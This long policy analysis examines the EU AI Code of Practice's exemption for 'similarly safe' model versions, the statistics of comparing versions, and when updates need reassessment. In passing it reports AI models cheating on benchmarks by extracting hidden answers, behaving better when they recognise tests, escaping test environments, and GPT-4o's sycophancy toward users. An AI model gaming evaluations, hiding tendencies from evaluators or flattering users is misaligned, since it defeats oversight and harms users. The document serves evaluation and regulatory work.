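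Providers can also choose a different reference for each risk. Suppose a provider has two assessed versions and wants to release a third, and that higher scores mean greater dangerous capability:

| Version | Cyber score | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding version (assessed) | 70 | 40 |
| Chat version (assessed) | 50 | 65 |
| New version | 65 | 60 |

The new version scores below the coding version on cyberattacks and below the chat version on manipulation, so it could pass the benchmark test for both risks. But it is the only one of the three that is strong at both. It might be able to talk an employee into revealing a password and then use it to break into a network. The benchmarks wouldn't show this, but a provider should notice it when looking for materially different risk scenarios.

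### References accepted because of their release date

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before 10 July 2025, so their providers could use them as references without having assessed them under the Code, as long as there were no reasonable grounds for doubt.

Without the date rule, there would have been no reference models at first, because no model could have completed the Code's assessment on the day the Code came out. The rule also makes some sense if the old model is still in use, because replacing it with an equally dangerous version adds little risk.

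The reference model doesn't have to still be in use. If the provider withdrew it a year ago, the new version brings back a risk that had gone away. And unless somebody has assessed the reference model, its release date is no evidence that its risk was ever acceptable.

The date rule does less harm than this might suggest, because it sets a fixed and fairly low ceiling on capability. According to OpenAI, even its best models of April 2025 couldn't yet pose severe risks, so a version that scores no higher than those models is unlikely to be among the most dangerous of late 2026. The ceiling is less reassuring for manipulation, because that risk depends more on how many people use a version.

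An attempt to raise the ceiling by relying on the EU's lifecycle rule should fail, because "model" means a single version in comparisons. If a provider first sold a model in June 2025 and released a much stronger version in 2026, the two are normally the same model in law, so the provider could claim that "the model" was on the market before the Code. But the stronger version itself wasn't on the market by then.

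### How small increases add up

Suppose a reference version scores 60 on a test of dangerous capability, the provider treats a one-point increase as negligible, and each new version scores one point more than the last.

| Version | Score | Increase over previous version | Increase over original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 60 | | |
| 1st | 61 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 62 | 1 | 2 |
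| 5th | 65 | 1 | 5 |
| 10th | 70 | 1 | 10 |

If the provider compares each version with the previous one, all ten pass and the score rises by ten points. If it compares them all with the original reference, only the first passes. In general, for the *n*th version:

- chained comparison: highest passing score = original score + *n* × margin
- fixed reference: highest passing score = original score + margin

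Safeguards can weaken in the same way. If the original's filter misses 1% of attacks and each new version's filter misses one percentage point more, the tenth new version misses 11%, so 11 times as many attacks get through as with the original, even though no single step looks large.

Whether the Code allows this depends on whether an exempt version can itself become a reference. A reference released after the Code must have completed the full assessment. A provider could argue that every version on sale has done so, because the Code requires a full assessment before any model goes on the market, and that an exempt version met this requirement by completing every part that applied to it.

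The rule on lost references suggests the opposite. It requires the provider to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that an exempt version hasn't completed it. This is the better reading because it fits the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On this reading, the second version in the table would have to be compared with the original reference, and it would fail. The provider could still raise the ceiling, but only by putting a newer version through the full assessment, including outside evaluation.

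Even on the more lenient reading, each version must pass the provider's own assessment. If the provider had set its limit at 68, after allowing for a safety margin, the ninth version would exceed it however small the last step was. But nobody outside the company would have evaluated any version up to that point. If the provider's tests understated the scores, the limit would give much less protection than it seemed to.

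The AI Office could settle the question by stating that a version can't be a reference for a risk if it relied on the exemption for that risk. A version that was exempt for manipulation but had a full assessment for cyberattacks could still be a reference for cyberattacks.

### How the exemption developed

The drafters changed the exemption considerably over several months. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) treated similarity to a model already on the EU market as evidence that a new model added no risk. A provider with that evidence didn't need outside assessors before release, unless it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The exemption applied even if the older model had not passed any assessment.

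This was a compromise between participants who wanted mandatory outside testing before release and providers, who objected that there weren't yet enough capable evaluators and that compulsory outside assessment could become a form of pre-approval.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), by the same group, split the idea into two tests. The first was for "safely derived" models, which a provider had made directly from an assessed "safe originator" model, for example by distilling, compressing or fine-tuning it. The second was for "similarly safe" models, which didn't have to be related to the reference model. The final Code merged the two tests.

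| Test | Acceptable reference | Link to the reference | Main duties removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Any similar model on the EU market | Similar design, training, capability and use | Outside assessment before release |
| Third draft, "safely derived" | Assessed under the Code | Made directly from it | Outside assessment before release; repeated evaluations; an early report on the model |
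| Third draft, "similarly safe" | Assessed, or on the market before 2 May 2025 | None required | Outside assessment before release |
| Final Code | Assessed, or on the market before 10 July 2025 | None required | Outside evaluation before release and evaluator access afterwards; some updates and summaries |

The final Code's test is looser than the third draft's. The third draft did not allow a similarly safe model to have any additional capabilities, tools or types of input and output. The final Code allows such differences if they don't materially raise the risk, and it lets providers disregard minor increases in capability. It also extends the exemption to evaluators' access after release.

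The final test is stricter in other respects. The test for derived models relied on benchmarks of general capability, which could miss a coding model that had become unusually good at writing exploits. The final Code calls for benchmarks relevant to the risk. It also adds the explicit safety margin for comparisons and the six-month deadline for replacing a lost reference model.

The "safely derived" category mainly helped providers by letting them reuse the original model's test results. The final Code covers this in a separate rule against duplicating assessments. A provider can therefore still reuse some earlier results for a fine-tuned version that fails the similarity test. For example, if fine-tuning makes a version better at hacking without changing its biology capabilities, the provider may need to run new cyber tests but could keep the biology results.

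### The case for the exemption and the case against it

The drafters wanted to avoid repeating risk assessments needlessly across versions. If a provider released one slightly different version a month and each needed a 20-day outside evaluation, the evaluations would take 240 business days a year, almost a full working year for one team. The team would do more good by spending that time on the most dangerous version. The exemption also lets a version whose only change is a better filter reach users without a month's delay.

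The drafters warned in the third draft that defining similar models too broadly could "open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The loophole is still a concern because the provider decides whether its own version qualifies, and a version that qualifies no longer needs the outside evaluation that might have shown the decision was wrong.

Errors are especially likely when comparing models' tendencies, because the third condition refers only to "known" differences. Suppose OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol after GPT-6 Astra, with Astra as the reference for loss of control. Sol is generally less capable, so it might well have passed the benchmarks. But in the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, Sol often attacked the tempting shortcut and Astra never did. Without that test, OpenAI might not have known about the difference, and Sol could have qualified for the exemption.

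The exemption is easiest to defend for models derived from a fully assessed one, such as a compressed copy or the same weights with an extra filter, because the provider knows exactly what it changed and can test for the likely effects. A separately trained model with the same scores may differ in ways nobody has thought to test. The final Code applies the same conditions to both, although the provider should need a wider safety margin for a separately trained model. Keeping the requirement that the exempted model be derived directly from the assessed one would have made the exemption safer, but it would also have meant more outside evaluations.

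It is hard to tell how much providers use the exemption. There seems to be no prominent public example, but a provider could have used it without the public knowing, because the justification goes to the AI Office in the Model Report and a version that qualifies may not need a public summary. METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe or safer models in a template that companies can adapt for their own safety frameworks, but the template isn't evidence that any company has relied on the exemption.

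OpenAI makes a similar inference when it uses plain GPT-5.5's safety results in place of results for GPT-5.5 Pro. That wouldn't be enough under Appendix 2. Pro's parallel reasoning could raise its scores, so OpenAI would have to run the relevant benchmarks on Pro itself and show that any increase didn't materially raise the risk.

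## Measuring whether two versions differ

To use the Code's exemption, a provider has to show that a new version scores no higher than its reference, apart from a negligible margin. Chance affects every test score, so the provider needs enough data to rule out a meaningful increase. It also has to measure both versions in the same way.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

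The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI first reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The later checkpoint did twice as well, but ten runs each is very little data. A standard way to check such a result is Fisher's exact test. It assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good and calculates how often chance alone would divide their nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. There are 167,960 ways to pick which 9 of the 20 runs succeed, and 105,840 of them give a more even split of 4 and 5. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one is therefore

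p = (167,960 − 105,840) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05, so this one isn't significant. But with ten runs each, only a very large difference would be. The later checkpoint would have had to finish 9 of its 10 runs, because with 8, p would still have been about 0.07.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. One common method, from the statistician Robert Newcombe, starts with a 95% interval for each pass rate. These run from 10.8% to 60.3% for the earlier checkpoint and from 31.3% to 83.2% for the later one. It then combines them around the observed gap of 30 points:

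- lower limit = 30 − √((60 − 31.3)² + (60.3 − 30)²) ≈ −12 points
- upper limit = 30 + √((83.2 − 60)² + (30 − 10.8)²) ≈ +60 points

The later checkpoint's pass rate could be anywhere from slightly lower than the earlier one's to 60 points higher. A provider could truthfully report "no significant difference", but this would not show that the two versions were equally dangerous.

The later checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On its own this evidence would also be weak (3 of 10 against 0 of 10 gives p ≈ 0.21), but both results favour the later checkpoint. AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

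Mixing up versions can also distort comparisons with other models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger April version that Project Glasswing's participants received. It suggests that confusion between the two helps explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the same rate as the earlier checkpoint AISI tested and half the rate of the later one.

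### Testing whether an increase is small enough

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. Here the provider wants to show that a new version is not much more dangerous. It picks a margin before the test, assumes that the true increase is at least that large, and has to produce enough evidence to reject the assumption. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version whose true increase equals the margin, the new version passes if

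observed increase + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

The standard error measures how much the observed increase would vary if the provider repeated the test. A small test has a large standard error, so it usually fails. The provider therefore has a reason to collect more data, whereas under an ordinary significance test it benefits from collecting less.

The number of test items depends mainly on the margin. Suppose that both versions really pass 50% of items, the margin is two percentage points, and the provider wants an 80% chance of passing if there is no true increase. If each version gets its own random sample of items, the number needed per version is

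n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,700.

The figure 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of items.

It takes far fewer items if both versions attempt the same ones. Most items are then easy for both or hard for both, and only those where one version passes and the other fails add noise to the comparison. If 10% of items change outcome, half in each direction, then

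n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,550.

The figure can be checked by working backwards. With 1,550 items, the standard error is √(0.10 ÷ 1,550), or about 0.8 points, and 1.645 times that is 1.3 points. The new version therefore passes if its observed increase is below about 0.7 points. If there is no true increase, it passes about 80% of the time, as intended.

The two kinds of test can give conflicting results in either direction, as the table shows for a margin of two points. The last two rows assume that both versions attempt the same items and that their outcomes differ on 10% of them.

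| Test | Observed increase | Largest plausible increase (one-sided 95% limit) | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs each | 30 points | 57 points | No | Not shown |
| 1,550 shared items | 0 points | 1.3 points | No | Yes |
| 15,500 shared items | 1 point | 1.4 points | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the new version is almost certainly a little more capable, but the increase is too small to matter if two points was a sensible margin. A statistical test can't show whether it was, because a two-point rise may be trivial on a broad chemistry quiz and serious on a test where each success means a working exploit. The provider also has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one that the new version meets.

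Running a few tasks many times doesn't replace having many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Repeating the tasks in those two thirds would reveal almost nothing new. METR's suite has 228 tasks. Even if all of them were independent and 10% changed outcome, the smallest margin the suite could support by the formula above would be about five points. Many of the tasks are variations on each other, in about 80 families. If each family counted as one item, the margin would be about nine points.

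Long tests of dangerous capabilities are also expensive. AISI's hardest network simulation, Zero Energy, took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15 hours and $168 per run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, 7,700 runs for each of two versions would cost about $2.6 million, excluding the cost of building thousands of different simulations. For tests like this, a provider can realistically rule out only large increases. It should state how large an increase it can rule out and allow for smaller ones in its safety margin.

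METR couldn't judge the new version GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by its score alone. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for this model, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The new model's horizon could therefore have been shorter than GPT-5's estimate or about two and a half times as long.

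METR still called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5. It had previously found that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create the risks it was assessing, and it saw no critical changes to the new model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting. This reasoning is sound when data are limited, but it depends on the evaluator having accurate information about what the developer changed.

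### When the measurement changes instead of the model

A score can rise or fall between two versions because the test changed. METR's time horizons show several ways this happens, partly because METR explains its methods in unusual detail. It estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

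Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) found that correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. METR also recalculated the earlier models, so its chart remained consistent. But a provider that compared a new version's corrected figure with a reference figure published in February could have drawn the wrong conclusion. If the new version's true horizon was 20% longer than the reference's and the correction lowered its result by 20%, its figure would have been 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the old one, and the more capable version would have looked slightly safer.

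Even with the correct formula, a model's estimated horizon can fall when the model improves. In one check, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which extended it further into the long tasks, where there was little data to constrain it. A new version that differed only in fixing those failures would therefore have scored lower than the old one.

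#### Revised and faulty tasks

The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at a particular kind of optimisation problem, and that a handful of tasks can shift the whole estimate. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

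Test developers also have good reasons to revise their tests. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR (2026), this made its time-horizon estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, so the longest time horizons depend heavily on those estimates.

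Repairing a test can have the same effect. If 10 of 200 tasks have a broken grader that rejects correct answers, and a model can solve all ten, fixing the grader raises its score by five percentage points. With a two-point margin, a provider that tested the reference before the repair and an identical new version after it would wrongly find an unacceptable increase. Running the reference again on the repaired test avoids this error, so the provider has to keep the old version in working order.

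Equal percentage increases in time horizon can also represent different amounts of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. A tenfold rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A provider that set its margin as "no more than 20% longer" would allow a larger real improvement at some points on the scale than at others.

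#### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Even a hard test can quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models pass it almost every time. The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, so their pass rates hardly distinguish them. But GPT-6.2 was faster and cheaper, which suggests that it is more capable or at least more efficient. When a test is saturated, a provider can still compare the time, cost or number of steps each version needs.

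Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a version always succeeds. Its true pass rate could be as low as 78%, since a version with that rate would pass 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Tests can also be too hard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful. Two versions that both score zero on such a task may still differ greatly in how close they are to succeeding. A more detailed score, such as how many of the necessary steps a design got right, would help show that difference.

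#### Different scaffolding

ARC-AGI-3 showed how much scaffolding can change one model's score. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks. This measures what each model can do more fairly, but two versions may be tested with different scaffolds. By contrast, AISI measures cyber time horizons using the same simple scaffold for every model and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens.

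Testing both versions with the same fixed setup can understate the gap between them, though. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a low cap holds back the newer version more. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that more would improve results further. A provider should therefore compare versions twice, once with identical settings and once with the best settings it can find for each. If the new version passes the first comparison and fails the second, the provider should go by the second under the Code's elicitation standard.

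#### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a bug in it or by using a method that the instructions forbid. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it treated these attempts.

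| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and runs. METR didn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the most advanced models of the time.

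This makes it risky to compare a version that cheats often with one that rarely does. If cheating counts as failure, a new version could be more capable and still score lower because it cheats on tasks it could have solved without cheating. If cheating counts as success, a version could appear to have improved at programming when it only looks for the answers more often. METR adds that a prompt's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to the prompt could produce a large change in the score.

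A provider could calculate all three figures for both versions and check whether the new version stays within the margin on each. For cyber risk, the provider should also look at how the model cheated, because breaking into a grading program is a hacking skill.

#### Models that recognise tests

A version can also score better because it recognises tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If the next version recognises 60%, they will measure 4%, even though both versions behave the same in real use.

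OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they would be if awareness had stayed the same. METR, writing about Sol, says it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the model might have learned to hide them. Evaluators can partly correct for this by estimating each version's awareness of tests and by using situations taken from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests.

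### Searching for differences nobody expected

A benchmark detects only the kinds of change its designers thought to measure. To find others, evaluators can look for any systematic difference between the two versions.

The simplest method is to compare results item by item. METR did this after Opus 4.6's surprising result and found that the improvement over Opus 4.5 on public tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% to 100%. The overall score did not show this specific new strength, which an assessor of AI research capability would want to know about.

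Evaluators can also give both versions thousands of ordinary prompts and have another language model suggest how the answers differ, for example that the new version gives more medical advice or admits mistakes less often. They then test each suggested difference on fresh prompts. This doesn't require access to the weights, so outsiders can do it too.

Chance limits this method in two ways. Rare behaviour may never appear in the sample. If a version does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

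1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 63% for 1,000 answers and 95% for 3,000. If the behaviour appears only after a secret phrase that no prompt contains, no number of answers will reveal it.

Checking many suggestions also produces false alarms. Suppose the language model proposes 200 differences, of which ten are real, and the evaluators' test detects 80% of the real differences and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. On average, they will confirm eight real differences and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed differences will be false. They can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence or testing again on new prompts, but they will then need more data to avoid missing real differences.

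#### Comparing models' internal workings

Evaluators with access to the weights can also compare the versions' activations, which are the numbers each version computes while it processes text. This is called model diffing. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as sarcasm or computer code.

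In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to study models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow area. By comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, they found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the feature made a model behave worse, weakening it made a model behave better, and its activity helped predict which models would misbehave. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

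Minder, Dumas and colleagues tried something closer to an open search in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They fine-tuned models for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact, and compared their activations with the originals' on the first few words of unrelated text. Amplifying the difference and adding it to a model's activations made the model write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these traces identified the purpose of the fine-tuning significantly better than agents that could only question the model.

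The result is encouraging for detecting hidden changes, but the test conditions made detection easier. The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as developers often do. Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would find an unexpected change in a normal commercial update.

Model diffing can also produce false alarms. A crosscoder is a tool that learns one set of features for two models and identifies which features only one of them has. In an earlier 2025 paper, Minder, Dumas and colleagues used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model. The standard training method often labelled features as new in the chat version when both versions had them, so an evaluator relying on it would have reported many new concepts that fine-tuning hadn't introduced.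 A different training method greatly reduced the problem.

Comparing the models' internals may not always be worth the extra effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), by Kempf and colleagues, compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model read and described the two versions' outputs. The methods performed about equally well, and the simpler one tended to find more general differences in behaviour. A provider with limited time could reasonably start with outputs and compare internals only for changes it suspects a model might conceal.

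A provider can measure any method's error rates before relying on it. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by comparing a version with itself, using two separate sets of answers, since any difference found must be due to chance. It can estimate the detection rate by fine-tuning several copies with known changes and counting how many of those changes the method finds. If the method reports 12 differences between a version and itself and 15 between the old version and the new one, most of the 15 are probably due to chance. If it finds only 4 of 20 planted changes, finding no differences is very weak evidence that the new version is unchanged.

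## Reassessing a model after it has been updated

Providers keep changing their models after release. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. A full risk assessment takes weeks, so a provider can't do one for every change. The Code therefore calls for light tests at chosen points in a model's life, and a full assessment when something seriously weakens the argument that the model's risks are acceptable.

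### Light tests and full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used per answer, or affordances (the model's tools and other means of acting). The provider chooses the points but must describe and justify them in its safety framework. It might, for example, test the model every month, after every 5% increase in training compute, and whenever the model gets a new tool.

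Light tests can be automated, and they don't have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation or outside evaluation. They can show that something has changed, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe. If the results are worrying, the provider has to test more widely or more deeply, or start a full assessment. Serious incidents and user reports can lead to the same step.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. It must do this before the model first goes on the market and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report. Each full assessment must cover all of these steps, but the provider can reuse earlier results that still apply instead of repeating the tests.

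### What triggers a full assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". This can happen even if the model stays the same. Suppose a provider accepted a model's cyber risk because a filter stopped 99% of attacks. That justification would still hold if the provider trained the model to write better poetry, but not if someone found a jailbreak that beat the filter half the time.

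Each Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A provider could write that its justification fails if the model scores above 70 on a certain cyber test, or if more than 1,000 people can use it without the filter. Specific conditions are useful because the provider commits to them before it has an update to defend. A condition such as "capabilities increase significantly" would leave the provider to decide later whether it had been met.

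The Code's further examples of grounds for an update include three changes to the model or its setup: further training, new tools and more computing per answer. New tools can even affect a model's legal class, since the European Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. An ordinary product feature can increase computing per answer. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much effort Sol puts into a response.

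A material change in how people use the model also counts. A model assessed as an office assistant poses different risks once power companies connect it to their control rooms. The provider may learn of such a change only by monitoring use. At a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories, the AI Office presented ways that analysing use after release can complement earlier tests (CADE Project, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

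Serious incidents and near misses are also reasons to reassess a model, even if they involved a similar model from another company. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a competitor with a comparable model should have checked whether its own safety argument relied on test environments that its model could escape.

Finally, better evaluation methods can show that an old assessment was wrong. Two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and discovering settings like these could undermine the assessment of every version that the provider had tested without them.

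### Planned changes and later discoveries

The deadline depends on whether the problem comes from a deliberate change by the provider. If a planned change would materially undermine the justification, the provider must finish the full assessment and update the Model Report before making the change available on the market. It normally has five business days from approving the report to give it to the AI Office.

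Companies often try an update on a small share of users first (an A/B test). The Code has no exception for small trials, so if the change is material and the users are ordinary customers, the safer reading is that the company has to do the assessment before the trial.

For problems discovered later, the Code gives the provider a "reasonable amount of time" but doesn't set a number of days. The change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card records a minor problem of this kind. On 22 September 2026, after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. That error is unlikely to undermine the case for accepting Astra's cyber risk, but a similar error in a hacking test could. If the corrected result made the risk unacceptable, the provider would have to act at once, without waiting for the new report.

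A provider may also make a planned change that it believes is minor and later find that it was material. Read literally, the rule on planned changes required an assessment before release. But a provider can only act on the grounds it has at the time, so a regulator would probably ask whether reasonable tests would have revealed the problem. The quality of the light tests therefore matters a great deal, because a provider that tests very little will rarely find grounds for a full assessment.

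Changes that make a model safer don't normally trigger a full assessment, although the provider should check for side effects. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%. OpenAI published the addendum 24 days after the update, and until then people were using a changed model without this account of its safety. The Code's deadlines for reports to the AI Office wouldn't necessarily have prevented this delay, because they don't apply to public documents like the addendum.

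### The six-month update

For its most capable models on the market, a provider must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update in three cases:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
2. The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

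The exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "material", so even a modest change in capability ends it. Changes outside the model don't count, so a model could gain ten times as many users in six months without needing the regular update, unless the growth undermined the original justification.

The exception for an upcoming release avoids two reports in quick succession, but it relies on the provider's plans. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI intended to release the model in October 2026 and cancelled it at the end of September. A provider that skipped updating its report because of such a plan would produce neither the update nor a report on the new model. The Code doesn't address cancelled releases, but since the exception applies only if the provider "will" release the new model, the skipped update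 should become due again.

The six-month duty also ends when newer models overtake the old one, even if millions of people still use it. After that, only the light tests and the general trigger would lead to a reassessment.

### Deciding whether five common changes need a full assessment

The Code doesn't specify which ordinary product changes are material. The table applies the Code's tests to five such changes. In each case, the evidence must come from the changed version or one that is at least as dangerous.

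| Change | Main concern | Starting assumption | Evidence that would justify no full reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Different tendencies, such as more flattery or fewer refusals | No full reassessment | The original case didn't depend on the old prompt, and side-by-side tests, including long conversations, show no meaningful increase in harmful behaviour |
| Browsing tool | Access to dangerous information; web pages that take over the model; actions on outside sites | Full reassessment | The last assessment already tested the model with equal or greater web access, including attacks hidden in web pages |
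| Tenfold increase in reasoning effort | Higher dangerous capability | Full reassessment | The last assessment used at least this much effort, or new tests at the higher effort stay below every danger threshold with the same safety margin |
| Relaxed filter for vetted users | Misuse by a dishonest customer or through a stolen account | Full reassessment of the risk that the filter addresses | A helpful-only version was already below the danger threshold, or the last assessment covered the same access for at least as many users with the same vetting |
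| Fine-tune for coding | Better hacking or AI research; weaker refusals | Full reassessment, reusing results for unaffected risks | Fully elicited cyber and AI research tests show no material increase, refusals still work, and short checks find no change in other risks |

For the browsing tool, a provider that planned ahead should have most of the evidence already, because the Code's elicitation standard covers planned tools.

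For reasoning effort, a provider might try to extrapolate from existing results. Suppose a model scores 60 on a cyber test and gains four points each time its effort doubles. A tenfold increase is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, so the expected score is

60 + 4 × 3.3 ≈ 73.

If the provider's limit is 70 after allowing for a safety margin, the provider should expect the updated model to exceed it. Even an estimate of 65 wouldn't be enough to skip the tests, because gains at low effort don't reliably predict gains at high effort, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

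The filter is the hardest case, because relaxing it doesn't change the weights or test scores. If the model is dangerous without the filter, the provider's argument now depends on how well it vets customers, so the provider has to test the vetting instead. It could, for example, have people apply under false identities and see how many get access.

A provider that decides against a full assessment still needs to write down why. The Code requires providers to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, and the AI Office can ask to see them.

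### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

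#### What changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. The update it discusses included changes meant to better use user feedback, memory and fresh data. OpenAI scores answers during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

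Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a small shift in weighting could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points lower than an honest one on the main signal but five points higher on user feedback:

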